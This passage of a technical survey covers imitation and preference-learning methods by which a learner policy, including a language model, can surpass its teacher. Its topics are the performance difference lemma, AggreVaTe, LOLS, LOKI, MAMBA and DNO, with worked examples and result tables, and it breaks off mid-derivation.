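A copied answer shows what the teacher did, but not how much better or worse another choice would have been. If finished work receives a score, developers can measure the difference by trying several choices, letting the teacher finish the work after each one, and comparing the scores. Research on this idea began in robotics and sentence parsing. It has produced guarantees that a learner can become strictly better than its teacher, and an explanation of why the improvement often stops early.

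### Value, advantage and the performance difference lemma

As before, a task has $H$ steps, $\mu$ is the teacher, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. A situation $s$ contains everything that has happened so far, including the number of steps taken. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and an action $a$ is the next word.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ to the end of the task. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage of the action is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. It is positive if $a$ is better than what $\pi$ does on average in $s$, and its average over $\pi$'s own actions is zero.

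The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, compares any two policies in these terms:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^\pi,\; a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big],$$

where $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution of situations that the learner reaches at step $t$. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give a short proof. Let $J_t$ be the expected reward when the learner takes the first $t$ steps and the teacher takes the rest, so that $J_0 = J(\mu)$ and $J_H = J(\pi)$. The total difference is then the sum of the differences $J_t - J_{t-1}$. In both $J_t$ and $J_{t-1}$ the learner takes the first $t-1$ steps, so both reach the same situations. At step $t$ the learner acts in one case and the teacher in the other, after which the teacher finishes in both. The difference is therefore the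 average of $Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$ over the learner's actions, which is their advantage.

The learner gets more reward than its teacher exactly when this sum is positive, even if some of the individual advantages are negative. The sum uses the teacher's values to score the learner's actions in the situations the learner itself reaches. Copying improves agreement with the teacher in the situations the teacher visits, but that agreement does not appear in the formula.

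The lemma is easy to check in the running example, which has only one step. The teacher's average score is 0.9, so the advantages of a, b and c are −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1. Weighted by the learner's probabilities, these add up to −0.4, which equals the learner's average score of 0.5 minus the teacher's 0.9.

The lemma compares average rewards, but it also applies to win rates if the reward for a finished response is its chance of beating the teacher's answer. The teacher's average reward is then exactly one half, $J(\pi)$ is the learner's win rate against the teacher, and the lemma splits the learner's margin above 50% into contributions from single words.

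### AggreVaTe and the best a single step can do

Ross and Bagnell turned the lemma into a training method called AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate". In each round, the current learner acts until a randomly chosen step, tries some action, and then lets the teacher complete the task. The program records the situation, the action and the reward that followed, which estimates $Q^\mu(s,a)$. It then trains the next learner on all the records so far to choose actions with high estimated values. After the last round, it keeps the learner that does best on validation tasks.

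DAgger also trains on situations the learner reached, but it treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a learner driving along a cliff. Once the car is over the edge, the teacher holds the wheel straight, which is easy to copy, so a learner that maximises agreement may drive off the cliff. AggreVaTe avoids this because it records a very low value for going over the edge.

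The guarantee follows from applying the lemma to the learners $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ of all $N$ rounds and averaging:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N J(\pi_n) = J(\mu) + H\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{gain}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{regret}}).$$

Here $\epsilon_{\mathrm{gain}}$ is the highest average advantage that any single policy in the learner's model class could have achieved in the situations those learners visited. The regret $\epsilon_{\mathrm{regret}}$ is how far the learners fell short of that advantage. No-regret learning algorithms drive this shortfall to zero as the number of rounds grows. If the model class contains the teacher, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{gain}}$ cannot be negative, because the teacher's advantage over itself is zero. It is positive if some policy in the class would improve on the teacher's choices in those situations.

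Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, state the guarantee in essentially this form. The original theorem promised only that the learner would do nearly as well as the teacher, because its proof compared the learner with the best action in every situation and dropped the teacher's own room for improvement. Sun and colleagues also replaced the retraining in each round with gradient updates suited to neural networks. For a small set of actions, one of their updates is

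$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_n(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q^\mu(s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. This has the same form as the solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the current learner as reference policy and the teacher's action values as scores. In experiments with simulated robots and sentence parsing, their learners could match the teacher and, when it was suboptimal, surpass it.

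The teacher's values are useful only if the learner can do roughly what the teacher would do next. Ross and Bagnell describe a teacher who takes a short road between two cliffs, where every policy in the learner's class would fall off. A longer, safe road exists, but the short one has better values because they are calculated with the teacher driving. The learner therefore takes the short road and falls. This failure of realizability could matter for a small language model that learns from a far larger one.

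Even with a perfect model class, the method aims only for the policy that takes the action with the highest $Q^\mu(s,a)$ in every situation. By the lemma, this policy is at least as good as the teacher, since none of its advantages are negative. But each of its choices is optimal only on the assumption that the teacher makes all the later ones. Once the learner has adopted these choices, further rounds add nothing, because the teacher's values stay the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning can keep improving because it re-estimates values for the improved policy. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) note in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* that a learner trained on the teacher's values therefore generally cannot do better than this one-step improvement.

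### A two-step tree

With a single decision, as in the running example, one step of improvement leads to c, the best response. With two decisions, one step may not reach the best outcome. Suppose a policy first chooses between going left, which earns 0.6, and going right, which leads to a second choice between an action worth 0.2 and one worth 1.0. The teacher goes left, but if it went right, it would choose the action worth 0.2. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner would choose the action worth 1.0 after going right.

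| Choice | Expected reward if the teacher finishes | Expected reward if the learner finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Left at the start | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*q* |
| After right, the teacher's action | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After right, the other action | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the teacher finishes the episode, going right has an advantage of −0.4, so AggreVaTe teaches the learner to go left and earn 0.6. It does so even if the learner went right in early rounds and learned to earn 1.0 there.

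If the learner finishes instead, going right becomes the better choice once $q$ exceeds one half. An untrained learner that copies the teacher's second choice would get only 0.2, so completing sequences with the learner helps only after it has practised on the right-hand branch. The policy that goes right and takes the 1.0 shows why the lemma allows negative terms. Its advantages are −0.4 and +0.8, which sum to its lead of 0.4 over the teacher.

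### Who begins the sequence and who finishes it

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied this choice in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* for tasks such as parsing, where a model builds its output step by step and receives a score at the end. In their terms, the roll-in policy produces the beginning of the output and the roll-out policy completes it. They also considered a mixed roll-out, in which the teacher completes the output with probability $\beta$ and the learner does so otherwise.

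| | Teacher finishes | Mixture finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher begins | May end far below the teacher | May end far below the teacher | May end far below the teacher |
| Learner begins | May miss large one-step gains | Recommended | Plain reinforcement learning |

Their first negative theorem covers the top row. If the teacher always begins, the training regret can vanish while the learner remains worse than the teacher by a fixed amount. In the proof's example, two first actions look equally good because the teacher could finish perfectly after either. The learner may pick the one the teacher never takes and end up in a situation it has no training data for.

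The second theorem is about learners that train on the teacher's completions. Their training regret can again vanish even though changing a single decision of the final policy could improve it by an arbitrarily large amount. In the counterexample, which resembles the two-step tree, the teacher's completions make one first action look slightly better than the other, but the learner would do far better by taking the other action and then following its own policy.

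Their method, Locally Optimal Learning to Search or LOLS, lets the learner begin and the mixture finish. A policy is locally optimal if no change to a single one of its decisions would improve it. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy drawn at random from the $N$ rounds and $\Pi$ the model class. Written for rewards instead of losses, the main theorem is

$$\beta\,\big(J(\mu)-J(\bar\pi)\big) + (1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\bar\pi}}\big[Q^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi)\big]-J(\bar\pi)\Big) \le H\delta_N,$$

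where $Q^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi)$ is the expected reward when $\pi$ chooses one action and $\bar\pi$ finishes. The first term is regret to the teacher. The second is regret to the learner's own one-step deviations, and it can't be negative.

The theorem makes no assumption about the teacher's quality, but it bounds only the weighted sum. If the teacher is very poor, the first term can be strongly negative, so the second can be large while the sum stays within the bound. The learner has then improved a lot on its teacher, but it may still be a poor policy and far from locally optimal.

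The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner will surpass its teacher. In the two-step tree, the teacher is locally optimal because going right and then following the teacher's policy earns only 0.2, so a learner that copies the teacher exactly has no regret of either kind.

The bound $\delta_N$ may also stay above zero however much data the learner trains on. It compares the learner with a benchmark that chooses one best action for the teacher's completions and another for the learner's. Suppose a learner in the tree goes left, but would take the 1.0 if it went right. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the benchmark is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8, but left and right are each worth exactly 0.6 under the mixture. No single choice can reach 0.8, and training does not favour right over left. Right is worth more when $\beta$ is below 0.5, which suggests relying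 on the teacher less as the learner improves.

Local optimality can also be slow to reach. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed tasks of $H$ steps on which any method that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of $2^H$ updates to reach local optimality from a bad start, even if it is given the exact value of every change. For 20 steps, that is about a million updates.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In dependency parsing, a policy links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. They trained learners with three kinds of teacher: an optimal teacher, a greedy teacher that acted well only when the right choice was obvious, and a teacher that chose arbitrary legal actions. The table gives the percentage of words linked correctly when the learner began the sequence.

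| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Mixture finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Learning from the teacher's completions worked best when the teacher was optimal, and performance dropped sharply as the teacher got worse. The mixture lost only about one point between the best and the worst teacher. When the arbitrary teacher also began the sequences, accuracy was below 69% regardless of which policy finished them.

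### Switching to reinforcement learning

A simpler way to avoid the conflict is to use the teacher first and drop it later. LOKI, a version of this by Cheng, Yan and colleagues, imitates the teacher for $K$ updates, then switches to policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage under the learner's own values.

LOKI draws $K$ at random between a minimum and a maximum, with probability proportional to $K^d$, which favours later rounds. It does this because imitation updates improve the learner on average over many rounds, but a particular round may be worse than the one before, so a fixed stopping point could fall on a poor round. The experiments used $d = 3$ and a minimum of half the maximum. Under smoothness and convexity assumptions, the expected performance at the switch is close to the teacher's, so the second phase behaves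 almost as if reinforcement learning had started from the teacher's policy. Because the second phase improves the policy, the first needs no value estimates and only minimises the KL divergence from teacher to learner.

Cheng, Yan and colleagues tested this on five simulated control tasks, with 25 random seeds each. The teacher was a policy whose reinforcement learning they had stopped early. On a two-legged walker, pure imitation matched the teacher after about 15 iterations and then stopped improving. The teacher's training had taken 100 iterations. LOKI improved as quickly as imitation, surpassed the teacher, and in the end performed as well as reinforcement learning that started from the teacher's policy.

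Two rival methods that estimated the teacher's values from data the teacher had generated did worse than plain reinforcement learning on the three walking and hopping tasks. Cheng, Yan and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimates for situations that only the learner reached. On the two simpler tasks, where the estimates generalised better, both methods surpassed the teacher. The lemma requires accurate teacher values in the situations the learner reaches, so one would expect such errors to hurt performance.

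RetireOPD, by Yu and colleagues, follows the same two-phase plan but uses measured progress to determine when to drop the teacher.

### Several teachers, and the learner as one of them

With several teachers, the learner has to decide whose values to trust. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, take the highest value that any of them has in a given situation, $f^{\max}(s) = \max_k V^{\mu_k}(s)$. This need not be the value of any actual policy, but the lemma survives the change. For any function $f$ that is zero at the end of the task, define

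$$A^f(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next situation. Along any run, the terms in $f$ cancel except for the first, so the learner's expected reward exceeds $f$ at the start by the sum of these advantages.

One obvious policy is to follow whichever teacher has the highest value in the current situation. It is at least as good as every teacher, but if one teacher is best everywhere, it only reproduces that teacher. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal instead improve on that highest value, $f^{\max}$, by one step, choosing the action with the largest advantage over it, $A^{f^{\max}}$. Neither rule is always better.

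Adding a second teacher to the two-step tree can help the learner. Suppose the second teacher also goes left, but would take the 1.0 if it were on the right. Each teacher earns 0.6, and so does a policy that follows the better of the two at every point. But $f^{\max}$ on the right branch is 1.0, so one step of improvement leads the learner right, where it earns 1.0.

Their algorithm, MAMBA, also has a setting $\lambda$ for how far it looks ahead before relying on the teachers' values. At $\lambda = 0$ it makes one-step improvements like AggreVaTe, and at $\lambda = 1$ it performs full reinforcement learning. Larger values allow more improvement but make the training signal noisier. On CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, AggreVaTeD clearly surpassed its teacher but stayed below the optimum. With the same teacher, MAMBA reached a higher reward at $\lambda = 0.9$, while $\lambda = 0.5$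 performed worst among the values tried.

Adding teachers that were strictly weaker than the first sped up learning in some tasks. The benefit shrank in more complex tasks, where the program had to estimate more value functions from the same amount of data.

*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) added the current learner to the set of teachers. The learner imitates a teacher in situations where that teacher still has the highest value, and builds on its own value elsewhere. This resembles the principle of continuing without a teacher once it is no longer better, but applies to each situation separately. In the original tree, a learner that would take the 1.0 raises the value of the right branch to 1.0 without a second teacher. The algorithm outperformed earlier methods on eight simulated control tasks. Its theoretical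 guarantee uses a snapshot of the learner from an earlier round, because a baseline that changes with every update is harder to analyse.

In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) also continually adjust how much the learner relies on the teacher, but they give it only the sequence of situations the teacher passed through, not the teacher's actions. The learner infers those actions from its own exploration, and a confidence measure shifts training between the teacher's data and the learner's own experience. They report rewards up to 130% higher than those of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a teacher, though this comparison doesn't measure how far the learner surpassed its teacher.

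### Applying the methods to language models

Language models suit these methods well. A robot is hard to put back into an arbitrary earlier situation, but a program can restart a language model from any partial text. Chang, Brantley and colleagues relied on this to train learners with the help of a guide, their word for the teacher. Their baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, with the learner both beginning and finishing every text. They compared it with three main variants:

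- In AggreVaTeD, the guide finishes texts, and the learner trains on the guide's advantages.
- In PPO++, the guide writes some of the beginnings, and the learner finishes.
- D²LOLS runs AggreVaTeD first and then PPO++. On film reviews the switch came after 20 of 100 updates, and on a sentence-writing task after 200 of 500.

AggreVaTeD has the guarantee given earlier, which requires no-regret updates and a model class that contains the guide. Chang, Brantley and colleagues argue that the second condition holds when the learner and guide share an architecture. For their guide it holds only approximately, because nucleus sampling gives some words a probability of exactly zero and the learner's network does not.

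PPO++ has a more ambitious guarantee, which compares the learner with the best possible policy $\pi^{\mathrm{best}}$. If one-step changes could improve the learner by at most $\epsilon$ on an equal mix of ordinary starting points and texts begun by the guide, then

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi^{\mathrm{best}}) - O\!\left(H^2 \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^{\mathrm{best}}}(s)}{d^{\mathrm{guide}}(s)}\;\epsilon\right),$$

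where $d$ gives how often each policy reaches a situation. The guide need not write well, but it must sometimes produce every beginning that the best policy would produce, which is a demand for coverage. If the best policy ever uses a word that nucleus sampling discards, the ratio is infinite and the bound says nothing.

D²LOLS guarantees that the learner ends up locally optimal and at least as good as the guide. Unlike LOLS, it does not require that roughly the same actions improve on both the guide and the learner. But the guarantee assumes update rules that never make the policy worse, which PPO only approximates. The experiments also added a KL penalty and a term that rewarded the likelihood of reference texts.

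There were three tasks. GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. T5-base, another small model, wrote a sentence containing three to five given words, and CIDEr-D measured how closely the result matched reference sentences. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts, with the win rate measured against reference summaries that people had preferred.

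| Method | Film reviews, sentiment score | Sentences, CIDEr-D | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model behind the guide | 0.55 | 14.32 | 44.3% |
| PPO | 0.97 | 16.91 | 54.3% |
| PPO++ | 0.97 | 16.94 | 55.0% |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 | 16.90 | 49.0% |
| D²LOLS | 0.97 | 16.96 | not reported |

Every method beat the fine-tuned model, including PPO, which used it only as a starting point. Learners can therefore surpass this guide, but the result doesn't show that they need guidance from it during training. The differences between PPO and the guided methods are small, and on the sentence task they are within the variation between the three training runs. The summary results come from a single run, and with a test set of about 6,500 posts, sampling error alone is roughly 0.6 points on each win rate. PPO++ had a clearer lead when each model wrote eight summaries and a reward model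 picked the best, with a win rate of 60.3% against 57.5% for PPO.

On summaries, AggreVaTeD scored above the guide's model but well below PPO, as expected if improvement stops after one step. The results on the first two tasks, where AggreVaTeD did not clearly trail PPO, may have another cause. According to the published settings, the guide wrote 80% of the beginnings on those tasks, whereas the guarantee concerns situations the learner reaches itself.

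These experiments did not test a guide much stronger than the learner. The two shared a base model, so the learner could plausibly do whatever the guide did next. Chang, Brantley and colleagues suggest GPT-4 as a possible guide, since their methods need only its text. The problem of the narrow cliff road could then return, because GPT-4 might successfully complete an opening that the learner could not, and AggreVaTeD would reward the learner for writing that opening.

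*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that needs only one worked solution per task and no teacher to finish the learner's attempts. A language model extracts intermediate results, or "reasoning points", from this reference solution. The learner writes its own attempt and receives a reward for each new point it reaches. Counting every word of the reference as a point would make the method close to imitation, while counting only the final answer would make it ordinary reinforcement learning.

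Fu and colleagues give full credit for earlier points once a later result has made them unnecessary, so if there are five points including the answer, any correct answer earns all 5. Counting only the points an attempt reached would tie the learner to the reference solution's route, because an attempt that reached four and then failed would earn 4, while one that found the answer by another route might earn only 1. The rewards along an attempt add up to its final count, just as the differences in the performance difference lemma add up to the total. If some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies under these rewards are exactly the best under a reward for correct answers alone.

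Without that condition, a policy could get a higher average score while solving fewer problems. One that is right 40% of the time and gets four of five points otherwise would average 4.4, while one that is right 50% of the time and gets nothing otherwise would average 2.5.

Partial credit makes the training signal much stronger on long tasks. If the learner reaches each of $n$ points with probability $p$, given that it reached the ones before, then rewarding only the final answer makes the signal-to-noise ratio shrink in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, that is a factor of about a thousand. With rewards for each segment, the ratio falls no faster than $1/\log n$ under regularity conditions. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, Fu and colleagues found that training on final answers made no progress, while segment rewards raised the success rate when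 the model had more room to reason at test time. A correct reference solution already gets full marks on its own problem, so the learner cannot score higher there, but it can find a shorter solution and learn to solve problems that have no reference solution.

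## What preference updates guarantee against the last round and against the teacher

The methods of the previous section need a score for finished work, but preference training often has only a judge that compares two answers. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, therefore defines the reward of a response as its chance of beating an answer from the current learner. With this reward, a short proof shows that each round, if carried out exactly, produces a learner that beats the previous one. Whether the learner also gains on its teacher depends largely on whether the judge's preferences form cycles.

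### The exact update

Let $\pi_t$ be the learner at the start of round $t$. The reward of response $y$ is its average win rate against the learner's own responses,

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big],$$

and the target for the next round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_t(x)}.$$

This update, known as soft policy iteration, solves the KL-penalised objective with the current learner as reference policy and $r_t$ as the score. It shifts probability towards the action with the highest value, whereas ordinary policy iteration switches to that action outright. Sun and colleagues used an update of the same form to improve on a teacher's action values, but here the baseline is the learner itself.

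With $\beta = 0.2$, the running example gives the following numbers.

| Response | Learner's probability | Chance of beating the learner's answer | Reweighting factor, relative to a | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.393 | 1.00 | 0.264 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.616 | 3.05 | 0.402 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.798 | 7.58 | 0.334 |

The new policy has a win rate of 61.7% against the old learner. Its win rate against the teacher is 53.6%, up from 41.1%, so one exact round is enough to surpass this teacher. The calculation does not use the teacher's answers, and the learner's entire gain comes from the judge.

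The proof that the new policy beats the old one starts from the fact that the target maximises

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi_t) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big].$$

A learner that stays where it is scores exactly one half, because it ties with itself and pays no penalty. The maximiser cannot score less than that, so

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)\big].$$

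In the example the KL divergence is 0.303, which guarantees a win rate of at least 56.1%. The true figure is higher because the inequality leaves something out. Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging it under both policies gives an exact formula,

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t) = \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\big],$$

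and 0.5 + 0.0607 + 0.0568 is indeed 0.6175. The learner therefore beats its predecessor in every round that changes it at all. The argument holds for any judge, with or without the Bradley-Terry model, but it does require the exact update.

### Learning the update from pairs

Nobody can compute $Z_t(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible text. DNO avoids it in the same way as DPO. Solved for the reward, the update reads

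$$r_t(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_t(x).$$

(The published formula has $Z_t(x)$ without the logarithm. The slip is harmless, because the term depends only on the prompt and cancels in the next step.) For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, DNO compares a goal $z$ with a prediction $\hat z$:

$$z = \sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1)-r_t(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

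The loss is $-z\log\hat z-(1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$, averaged over pairs. It is smallest when $\hat z = z$, and a policy that satisfies this on every pair is the target. The pairs can come from any source, including the teacher, without changing the target, but the source affects how much data training needs.

The goal $z$ is milder than the judge's own preference. In the example, the judge prefers c to a 88% of the time, but the win rates of c and a against the learner differ by only 0.405, so $z = \sigma(0.405) = 0.60$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, which keeps $z$ between 0.27 and 0.73.

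Rosset and colleagues bound how far the learned policy $\hat\pi_{t+1}$ can be from the exact target after one round of training on $N$ pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat\pi_{t+1},\pi_{t+1}\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\mathfrak{C}_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is total variation distance and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the model class. The theorem has two assumptions. The first is realizability: for every policy that training might reach, the model class must also contain the exact update of that policy. The other is that no policy in the class gives a response more than $e^{R_{\max}}$ times, or less than $e^{-R_{\max}}$ times, the probability that the current learner gives it. The coefficient $\mathfrak{C}_t$ measures how well the training pairs cover the responses that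 the target and the learned policy would give.

The proof first shows that a small loss means $\hat z$ is close to $z$ on the training pairs, which limits the error in the differences between rewards. It then uses the coefficient $\mathfrak{C}_t$ to convert errors on the training pairs into errors on the responses that matter. Since a win rate can change by at most the total variation distance, the learned policy still beats its predecessor if its distance from the target is smaller than the target's margin. In the running example that margin is 11.7 percentage points. Halving the bound on the distance takes four times as many pairs.

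In practice, Rosset and colleagues trained a version closer to iterative DPO, because estimating an accurate win rate for every response would require a great many judgements. In each round, the judge ranks several of the learner's answers together with the teacher's. Training applies the DPO loss only to pairs that are far apart in this ranking, and the final policy is the one from the round that does best on validation data.

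The DPO loss corresponds to $z = 1$, which a difference in win rates can never produce. But multiplying both the reward and $\beta$ by the same constant leaves the exact target unchanged and pushes $z$ towards 1, so the DPO loss is a reasonable approximation when $\beta$ is large. This scaling requires more data, because $\sigma$ is almost flat near 1 and a small error in the predicted probability can correspond to a large error in the reward. Pairs with a wide gap need less scaling, which is the theoretical reason for keeping only those.

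### Beating the last round without beating the teacher

Rosset and colleagues write that steady improvement from round to round helps the learner improve even over a strong teacher. This may well happen in practice, but the teacher does not appear in the proof. If preferences are cyclic, the learner can beat its predecessor in every round while its win rate against the teacher falls.

Suppose the judge always prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors, as in the game. The teacher always plays rock. The learner starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and makes exact updates with $\beta = 0.1$.

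| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate against the previous round | Win rate against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | | 85% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.194 | 0.805 | 78% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.991 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.000 | 0.485 | 75% | 26% |

The learner begins by playing mostly paper. Scissors is the best reply to that, so the update moves the learner towards scissors, which loses to a teacher that plays rock.

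This cannot happen with Bradley-Terry preferences, because a response with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opponent. The reward $r_t$ therefore rises with the score, and each update moves probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring responses. This raises the learner's win rate against every fixed opponent, including the teacher. In the running example with $\beta = 0.2$, the learner's win rate against the teacher is 53.6%, 64.9% and 70.7% after the first three rounds, and it approaches the maximum of 73.8% with further rounds.

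This argument holds whenever the responses can be ordered so that a higher response does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. This assumption is weaker than the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies repeated preference training, calls such preferences strongly transitive.

A developer who is worried about cycles can change the yardstick. If the reward is the chance of beating the *teacher's* answer, the argument about staying in place gives

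$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{t+1}\succ\mu) \;\ge\; \mathcal{P}(\pi_t\succ\mu) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the teacher. The win rate against the teacher can then never fall, whatever the judge's preferences. In the rock-paper-scissors example it rises from 85% to over 99.9% in a single round. The drawback is that the learner heads for the best reply to one particular opponent. Here that means always playing paper, which loses every comparison with scissors.

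The ranking step in DNO's practical version lies between these two cases. If the learner writes five answers, each is compared with the other four and with the teacher's, so the opponent is a mixture of four parts learner to one part teacher. An exact update would improve the win rate against that mixture. The win rate against the teacher could still fall, but only if the win rate against the previous learner rose enough to offset it.

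### What a Nash policy guarantees

DNO is designed to find a Nash policy. One always exists if the class contains every mixture of a finite set of responses. The win rates of two policies against each other add up to one, so the comparison is a constant-sum game, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* points out that existence then follows from von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. By definition, a Nash policy has a win rate of at least one half against every policy in its class, including the teacher if the class contains it. An approximate Nash policy that falls short by $\epsilon$ has a win rate of at least $\tfrac12-\epsilon$.

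The Nash policy matches the teacher but need not surpass it. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash policy plays each option a third of the time, so it wins exactly 50% against a teacher that always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every time. The same is true whenever the Nash policy gives every response some probability. No response can have a win rate above one half against the Nash policy, and the average of these win rates under that policy is one half, so each response must win exactly half the time. The policy therefore also wins exactly half the time against every possible teacher. If one response beats each of the others more than half the time, as in the running example, the Nash policy always gives that response and surpasses every teacher that sometimes gives a different one.

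The condition on the policy class also matters. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, considers only policies that can give the same responses as the reference policy. If the learner in the running example could never give c, its best option would be to answer b every time. It would then win 52.3% of comparisons with the original teacher but only 26.9% with a teacher that always answers c.

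Most methods also keep a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, at a price $\tau$. The two players in the game then have the payoff

$$J(\pi,\pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove that this game has a single Nash policy $\pi^\star$, which is the same for both players. Its payoff against any policy in the class is at least one half. Putting the teacher in the opponent's place and moving the penalties to the other side gives

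$$\mathcal{P}(\pi^\star\succ\mu) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The guarantee weakens as the teacher gets further from the reference policy. In the running example, with the original learner as reference and $\tau = 0.2$, the Nash policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.272, 0.374 and 0.354. The longer form of the bound guarantees a win rate of 48.8% against the teacher, and the shorter form 42.5%. The actual win rate is 53.9%, so the bound is rather pessimistic here. With a large enough penalty, though, the Nash policy would lose to the teacher more often than it wins, because it approaches the reference policy, which wins only 41.1% of the time.

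The KL divergence can be very large for whole texts. Ye and colleagues measured an average of 456.4 between the responses of two Google models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. If the larger model were the teacher and the smaller one the reference policy, the shorter bound would guarantee nothing unless $\tau$ were below about 0.0011. Teachers are usually chosen because they write differently from the learner, so this guarantee is probably weakest in the cases of most interest.

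Ye and colleagues also mention a different payoff, the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers one response to the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds are the difference between the two responses' scores. The game then splits into two separate problems, each with the ordinary KL-penalised objective, and both players have the same standard solution. If the payoff is the win rate, each player's best choice still depends on the other's, even under the Bradley-Terry model.

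### The average of the rounds and the last round

Repeated updates do not necessarily reach a Nash policy, as the rock-paper-scissors table suggests. Many guarantees concern the average over all rounds instead. For DNO's exact update, a standard argument from online learning gives one directly against the teacher. For a single prompt, the update changes the distance from teacher to learner by

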